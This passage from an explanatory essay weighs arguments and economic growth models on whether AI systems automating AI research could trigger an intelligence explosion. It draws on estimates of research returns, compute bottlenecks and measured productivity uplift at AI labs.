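François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Chollet argues that intelligence always develops in a body, a culture and an upbringing, and is always adapted to particular problems. In his view, improving the brain alone is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. He adds that if raw brainpower were what counted, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over the world, and they don't.

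Yudkowsky's best reply is that a chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body and surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee has achieved little more than the average one, yet humans still walked on the Moon. Human brains are all roughly the same size and design, so the small differences between them are weak evidence of what a quite different design could do.

He also accuses Chollet of moving from "some experience is necessary" to "so much experience is necessary that everything slows down". His example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go from scratch in three days and surpassed what people had learned over centuries. This example doesn't settle the question, because the rules of Go fit on a page and a computer can simulate the whole game perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero's surroundings cost almost nothing to provide. A machine that designs other machines needs experiments,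 and some of those are expensive. Chollet was right that surroundings matter, but an AI researcher's surroundings are mostly code, data and chips, which a lab already has.

Chollet's other objection draws on science, which he regards as perhaps the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. Scientists use their discoveries to make more discoveries, and their numbers have grown exponentially. Yet in his view physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years. He argues that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

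Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history, but he blames human institutions and would not expect the same trouble inside a single well-organised machine. A remark by Chollet, in a rough transcript of AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, partly supports him. Chollet suggests that the scientific community adjusts itself to keep progress linear because it expects linear progress. If so, the steady pace would partly reflect scientists' habits, which machines need not share.

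Alternatively, the problems may be getting harder, so that it takes exponentially growing effort just to keep up. That would be a serious obstacle for AI too, but it would not rule out acceleration. Training a new scientist takes more than twenty years, while a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power. Whether effort could then grow faster than difficulty is an empirical question. Nobody has a good way to measure the total significance of physics, and Chollet's straight line is partly a guess.

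### One machine against a whole community

Good moves rather quickly from a machine that outperforms any one person to a machine that outperforms all the people who built it together. Designing a modern AI model took thousands of researchers, along with their software, their suppliers and several decades of earlier work. A machine could be cleverer than each of those researchers and still be worse at designing AI than all of them working together.

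Chollet argues that civilisation will create superhuman AI, but that such an AI can no more create something greater than itself "than any of us can". *When Machines Improve Machines* raises much the same objection on the grounds that a huge system of people and tools designs each new machine.

The objection also exposes a gap in Chalmers's version. He treats it as true by definition that if there is any AI+, there is one more intelligent than its creator. This holds if the creator is a person, but if the creator is a community, AI+ might exist for a long time before any machine could out-design that community.

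The usual reply is that there would be more than one machine. Once a lab has trained a model it can run as many copies as its computers allow, and none of them has to go to school first. Suppose that each copy works around the clock and thinks ten times as fast as a person, which is at the low end of the crude estimate for OpenAI's mathematical model. In a week it gets through as many hours of thought as 42 people working 40 hours each. Twenty-four copies would match a research staff of a thousand. Chalmers makes a more dramatic comparison in his 2012 reply, with a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. (Much of that time went on building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which no amount of thinking would have done in a second.)

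Copies might also cooperate better than people. Human researchers have to explain their ideas in words, repeat each other's training and deal with committees. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves, but he was reading the team's public discussions during the game, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the evidence a good deal. The game suggests that large groups are inefficient, though the team still played far better than its strongest regular members could have alone.

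The comparison in hours also has weaknesses. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so the thousandth copy may find little that the first hundred missed. A human community benefits from disagreement among its members. Each copy also takes computing power that the lab could have used for experiments.

Still, the objection is much weaker once the machines work with the community instead of competing against it, because they don't have to out-design a lab of a thousand people to make that lab faster. Chollet expects AI to contribute to civilisation in this way, but he denies that the contribution would change the pace of progress very much.

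### How long the growth would have to last

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he questions how fast their intelligence would grow after that. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

He points out that fast growth has often stopped. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth rate has been falling for decades.

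Thorstad expects AI progress to slow for several reasons. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones. He insists that this difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so a more intelligent researcher would face it too. A single bottleneck can also hold up the whole process, because speeding up the other steps doesn't shorten the slow one (Amdahl's law). Chips also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

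All of this is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the slowdown would begin. Even as new ideas get harder to find, the rate of discovery can rise if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Thorstad acknowledges that many supporters of the hypothesis already include diminishing returns in their models.

His most original objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. Over several decades, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other demanding tasks. If intelligence grew in proportion to computing power, he points out, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972, and few people would say they are.

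Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already warned that the same machines could show explosive growth on one measure of intelligence and none on another. The choice of scale explains little about the result for weather forecasts, however. Thorstad is right to ask supporters which measure they have in mind, and why a higher score on it would make a machine a better designer.

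The strongest objection to his position is that the loop doesn't have to run forever. Chalmers's argument requires only enough generations to reach AI++. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 generations, or a little over three years at 24 days each. MIRI's reply to Chollet makes a similar point about limits in general, noting that a fireproof suit won't protect against a supernova even though a supernova's heat is finite.

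Thorstad allows for this, saying that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Machines that became seven times better at AI research and then stopped improving, as in the third row of the table, would not produce a singularity by his definition, but they could still do several years' worth of today's research in one year.

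## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Whether a series of improvements continues depends on how much each one helps produce the next and how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find. People have used equations to model both effects in AI since at least 1985, and the results depend heavily on a few assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Suppose that the speed of computers doubles in two years, and that computer programs then take over all the work of speeding them up. The programs now run on computers that are twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

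Ord's account simplifies a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from the price of computing, which had been halving about every four years. He assumed that the price would fall at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, including AI systems, and that someone would spend a fixed sum each year on adding more AI systems. As the price falls, the same sum buys more AI systems, which make the price fall faster.

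In his equations, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if one year's budget, at the starting price, buys as much ability as all human computer scientists combined. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations have broken down. He instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

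The model's weakness is that it implies a community of fixed size would keep halving the price every four years forever. As Ord points out, real chip makers have needed more and more people and money to keep improving their chips.

### When each doubling takes more work

Eth and Davidson have a toy model in which research gets harder. It starts with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems.

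In one version, the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The growing team needs 3 months for the second and 4.5 months for the third, so progress slows down. In the other version, the second doubling takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before. Starting with the first, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

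Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But each doubling also doubles the number of workers, so progress slows only if the next doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

Economists had an equation for this contest long before anyone applied it to AI. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a country with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a model that fitted better. Its central equation is

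rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where ^ means "to the power of". *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The other two symbols describe the obstacles:

- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.
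- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, that rate falls by 29% each time technology doubles.

A fixed number of researchers therefore produces ever slower percentage growth. Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, so the long-run growth rate in Jones's model depends on factors such as population growth. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research within the model produces growth, but factors outside it set the long-run rate.

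### Replacing the researchers with AI

To apply the equation to AI, let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and let AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently the systems use it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Efficiency now appears twice, because it both makes further ideas harder to find and adds to the workforce. The percentage growth rate is δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β). With computing power fixed, this rate increases with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r*, which equals λ/β in this model, is greater than 1.

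If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the lab would need 1.78 times as many researchers to keep up the same percentage growth. The same chips can now run twice as many, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the times for infinitely many doublings add up to about 7.5 years, when the model reaches a singularity. If β is 0.7 instead, the lab would need 2.24 times as many researchers but gets only twice as many, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

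The table gives the number of doublings in each case if the first takes 6 months.

| Time since the start | β = 0.7 (*r* = 0.86) | β = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 3.6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 years | 7.8 | 10 | 16 |
| 7 years | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| 7.5 years | 10.5 | 15 | no finite answer |

The three cases are almost the same after one year, but by the seventh year a modest difference in β leads to very different outcomes.

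The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how soon. If nobody duplicated any effort (λ = 1) and β were 0.83, *r* would again be 1.2. But each doubling would take 11% less time than the one before, and the singularity would come after about 4.6 years.

Ord uses the letter *r* differently, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His *r* crosses 1 at the same point as the ratio, where λ equals β, but elsewhere the two values differ. In the example with a singularity, his *r* is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

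Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. In an example by Eth and Davidson, software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and *r* is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle, yet the software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year.

### The time round the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each new idea immediately made the AI researchers more productive. In practice, somebody has to put the idea into a new system, and often train that system, before it can help. Ord's main result, from August 2026, is that this delay changes the mathematics.

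His example is a rule under which AI improves at a rate equal to the square of its current ability. If ability starts at 1 and improves continuously, it reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinity at time 1. If AI instead improves in generations, each lasting one unit of time and adding the square of the current ability, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. Ability still grows very fast, but it is finite in every generation.

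Shortening the generations does not restore the singularity. In the last column below, each generation is a tenth as long and adds a tenth as much.

| Time | Continuous improvement | Generations of length 1 | Generations of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | none | 2 | about 16,000 |

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain over that period is finite, however steep the growth rule.

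A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when infinitely many generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, fail it because their total grows without limit. Generation times of 1, ¼, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, meet it, with a total of about 1.64 years. In Ord's retelling, Solomonoff's model also meets the condition, because each round takes half as long as the one before.

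Neither condition can make up for the other, so a loop with a singularity can grow far more slowly, for a long time, than one without. Ord compares two imaginary loops. In the first, the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each generation multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. If the times are in years and ability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, then to a 620-digit number just over two years in, but there is never a singularity. In the second loop, the generation times shrink very slightly faster, and the gains in ability are only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. This loop reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years, but at the end of the first century its ability is only about 500. The first loop would surely be more worrying to live through.

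The theorem therefore has little to do with how dangerous or how fast self-improvement would be. It mainly corrects the standard equation, in which all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. More general continuous equations allow a few exceptions. For example, if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, progress would outrun every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Ord found that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", had preferred this rule because it avoids the infinity. This exception is narrow among continuous equations, and a little duplicated effort could remove it. But when generations take time, extremely fast growth without a singularity is normal.

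Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes an AI researcher good, so the gains would probably run out quickly. Better training methods take months to yield gains, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

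He sketches a possible alternative in which progress starts out exponential, at the pace human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter and growth speeds up. Eventually the loop can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential until ability nears some ceiling.

In an illustrative example, the first trip round the loop takes 180 days, each later trip is 10% shorter than the one before, and every trip makes AI 10% better. AI improves by only about 21% in the first year. If the trips could keep shrinking, there would be a singularity after 1,800 days, or just under five years. If no trip can take less than a week, the limit has no effect until about four years and nine months in, when AI is 19 times better than at the start. The limit rules out a singularity, but AI then improves more than a hundredfold every year. Ord warns that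 even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Retraining, chips and money

Eth and Davidson had already concluded that the time it takes to train each new system would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A lab can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs as well as to build larger models. In their example, training takes two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold. The lab could use a factor of 3 to cut the training time to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. It could also rely more on improvements that need little or no retraining, such as better prompts or software around the model.

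This answers the objection for several rounds, but not for infinitely many. The lab can't use the same gain both to shorten training and to make the model more capable. Eth and Davidson don't claim that training time could keep falling forever, and they don't need to, since they are asking whether progress could become extremely fast.

Fixed computing power also limits how many experiments AI researchers can run. The substitution *L* = *C* × *A* omits this limit because it treats chips only as a means of running the researchers themselves. Eth and Davidson reply that experiments need less computing power as algorithms become more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

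But they also admit that β could be higher than the historical record suggests if computing power stopped growing. Algorithms improved while computing power was growing fast, and each increase may have made possible new, easy discoveries that only worked at the larger scale. With the chips fixed, those new opportunities would stop appearing.

In reality, the chips are unlikely to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research fields and the economy around them. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so better AI software might help design better chips, which would run more AI. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

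Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the strength of that loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.7, revenue could determine whether progress accelerates. The direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries is 1 − β, or 0.3, and the loop through AI labour adds 0.6, for a total of 0.9, so progress slows. Now suppose that every 1% gain in efficiency brings in enough revenue to expand the lab's computing power by 0.25%. That adds 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15, which raises the total to 1.05. Progress then accelerates, although neither software nor money would have been enough alone.

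Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. Full automation of software research, together with only 5% automation in other fields, produced a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough, but how quickly it can do so is much of what sceptics dispute. Ord's theorem also applies to any such date. If training a model or building a data centre takes some minimum time, the six-year date can only mark when growth would become very fast. The money loop is probably among the slowest, because a company has to earn the revenue, order the chips and find the electricity before any new researcher starts work.

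### Too many researchers at once

Automation could also produce more researchers than anyone can use. Jones's equation doesn't include this limit. In the equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a hundred or a hundred billion, so with enough researchers, technology could advance arbitrarily fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose engineers want to double its efficiency. However many engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to think of an improvement, install it and test it before starting the next round. In AI research, too, many steps in a training run depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating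 each other's work and learn from each other's results.

He solves this by adding a limit on how much research effort the current tools can absorb. If a lab has a million AI researchers but can only coordinate ten thousand, it gets the work of ten thousand. Better tools raise the limit, and the outcome depends on how fast they raise it. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

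Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion. He expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, so the limit should jump when machines replace human researchers. But he complains that hardly anyone has measured how fast it would rise after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping. The experiment would be fairly cheap, and its result could change the forecasts a good deal.

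### What a model can settle

The models identify the quantities that determine whether Good's explosion would happen. They also show that diminishing returns alone don't rule it out, because ideas get harder to find in every equation here that uses β, including those that produce an explosion.

The values of λ and β have to come from data, and the available estimates are too rough and too close to the threshold to settle whether the loop can sustain acceleration. Eth and Davidson's range for *r* with fixed hardware includes values above and below 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

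Better measurements of λ and β would help only up to a point. The standard equation assumes that both stay constant, so that this year's values determine all future growth, and nobody has a strong reason to believe that. Eth and Davidson defend their formula with evidence from other industries, where costs have often fallen by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled, but they call most of their support speculative or indirect. They also expect *r* to fall eventually, since software on a fixed set of chips must have some limit. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity unless one assumes a formula, because slow growth can later speed up and fast growth can later slow down. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, its growth would reach 120% a month after a year,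 but the measure would never become infinite in a finite time. Many people would still conclude from the first three months that a singularity was coming.

The choice of measure can also produce a singularity from a modest improvement. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and finally none at all. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but its reliability rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite for a system that does routine computer work perfectly but still can't do original research.

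Because *A* usually stands for efficiency, the standard model describes growing numbers of the same kind of AI researcher. Ord says this isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. It may underestimate what would happen, since AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent. But a lab with unlimited copies of today's systems might still be stuck on work whose answers are hard to check.

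Ord suggests tracking the generation time, which is how long each trip round the loop takes. He thinks governments might require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. A company could measure it much more easily than intelligence, and if it stopped falling, that would be a sign that the fastest phase of acceleration was ending.

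## What past research data say about the strength of the loop

Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in many older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that research is getting harder everywhere they looked.

### Chips, crops and medicine

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues divide the yearly growth of each field's technology by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers from research spending, because companies publish budgets more often than headcounts. Dividing that spending by the average income of men with a college degree gives roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired. If a fixed team could keep a technology growing at a steady percentage, growth per researcher would stay constant.

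Research productivity in computer chips fell steeply. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research effort behind that steady growth rose 18-fold. The estimated increase is 8-fold if each company's research budget counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and about 350-fold if only Intel is counted, which did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

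Research productivity has fallen in other fields too. Research on better corn seeds grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while its productivity fell 52-fold, or 12-fold if research on crop protection is included. Research on cotton, however, became more productive when crop protection is included. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, and its productivity has fallen 41-fold.

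These numbers show that a fixed staff could not have kept up the pace. People often cite them as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but they don't directly answer whether one is possible. Whether a loop can sustain itself depends on *r*, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chip density doubled more than 21 times over the period and research effort only about four times, so *r* for chips was roughly 5. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously, even though each idea was harder to find than the last. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies the same calculation to the US economy and gets an *r* of about 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the two values of *r* differ by a factor of almost twenty and fall on opposite sides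 of 1.

The data for the whole economy are also weak because technology and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly that it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of figures carry about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations. From these data alone, they can't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. Hardly anyone believes that, but people who reject it are relying on something other than these figures.

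### Estimates of *r* for software

Software research is closer to the case of an AI improving itself, and Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into equivalent reductions in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

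| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The last four ranges are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1.

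For each of those four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress over the whole period, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. The figure for SAT solvers has especially little support. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They call their conclusions tentative, and a different way of counting researchers could change them a lot.

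The chess estimate has problems too. Simply dividing one growth rate by the other would have given 2.4, about three times the figure from the more careful method. The value of 5 for chips comes from the same simple division, so it may also be far off. Counting tests also measures experiments more than thought, whereas AI would mainly add thought.

None of these programs is a language model, but Eth and Davidson's range for AI software also has values on both sides of 1.

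### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct estimate for today's AI labs, in September 2026. They needed three numbers.

The first is *r*. By one widely used estimate, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. They assume research effort has tripled each year too, which gives an *r* of 1. The second is how much the models improve when methods get better. Across past models, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles (or about 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by the same amount as doubling compute.

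The third is how much research effort each extra ECI point adds. There is almost no evidence on that, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose a lab doubles its algorithmic efficiency and its next model scores 4.5 points higher. With *r* at 1, the lab needs twice as much research effort to make the next doubling arrive as quickly as the last. The 4.5 points therefore have to double its effort, which requires an increase of 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point (with continuous compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research about 15% more productive.

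They then looked for a real figure to compare. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the ECI rose by 16 points. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about 48%, short of the 100% the loop needs.

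Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a true fourfold gain on the tasks where people use AI would raise total research effort by less, because people's work is only one part of research. The comparison is also mismatched because the engineers were surveyed about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

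But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the figure is rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Hypothetically, if uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

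They also suggest another way to estimate the missing number. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If a lab spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget that goes on running those copies shows how much they contribute. Multiplying that share by the 15% to 30% gives the gain per point. For the gain to reach 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. Labs don't publish the share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, but OpenAI has reported that the part of its research compute going to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

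That growth also makes their value of *r* doubtful. If labs are adding AI labour so quickly, research effort is probably more than tripling each year, and *r* is below 1. Their staff figures count all of a company's employees, including those who do no research. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more, from 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. The table shows how these differences affect the strength of the loop if research effort triples each year and one ECI point is still worth 1/4.5 of a doubling. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 1.

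| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | 1.4-fold uplift over 16 points | 2-fold uplift | 4-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination exceeds 1, and it depends on a survey answer that Cunningham and colleagues don't believe. Still, the strongest loop in this small table is ten times as strong as the weakest, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single entry.

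### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam's estimate is more pessimistic. He thinks the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away", though he still expects AI to advance incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. He seems to be using Cunningham and colleagues' model, since his chart of the loop's strength credits the Elasticity Institute, to which they belong.

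In that model, his claim puts the strength of the loop between 0.1 and 0.2, while their own rough figure of 9% per point puts it at 0.56. For the model to match his claim, some input has to be much lower. If *r* is 1, AI can have multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. That is quite plausible, because it includes the low end of what METR's survey found. If the fourfold uplift were real, *r* would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.35. Returns that low would be similar to those for the whole US economy but well below all five central estimates for software.

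Naam's range therefore looks reasonable as an average for the past two years, if engineers have overestimated their gains as badly as many people suspect. It is a weaker guide to the next model, for the same reason that the 9% is. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A large gain in research labour may add little to a lab's progress if the lab has no spare chips to test the new ideas on. Suppose AI gives a lab ten times as many researchers but no extra computing power. They might choose and design experiments so well that the lab learns much more from each one, or they might spend most of their time waiting for the same machines.

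Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace experimental compute, and the loop depends on *r* in the usual way. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps total research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if it would also have accelerated with a fixed human staff, which the record from chips, crops and medicine makes very unlikely.

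Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by buying much more of it per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. The data show this pattern, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

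However, researchers may need experiments close to the size of the lab's best model, and those have become more expensive as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

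The same data support opposite conclusions and are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did. The estimate based on raw computing power isn't secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold,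 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same. Their reply holds only if researchers must work near the frontier. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, and AI gets better at making those predictions, the supply of chips would limit research less. Whitfill and Wu's estimates hold the quality of such predictions constant.

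### Gains that appear only at large scale

Chips could also limit the loop by limiting progress in algorithms. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

In one study, researchers trained small models and removed well-known improvements one at a time to see how much more computation each model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

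Most of the missing gain appears to come from scale. The largest single improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to Transformers, the type behind current language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' smaller training runs, Transformers needed about an eighth as much computation as LSTMs. In larger runs they needed about a twenty-ninth, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that by 2023 the advantage had grown to several hundred times. A lab that had stayed with small models would have gained much less from the same discovery. They estimate that small training runs became only about 20 times more efficient over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

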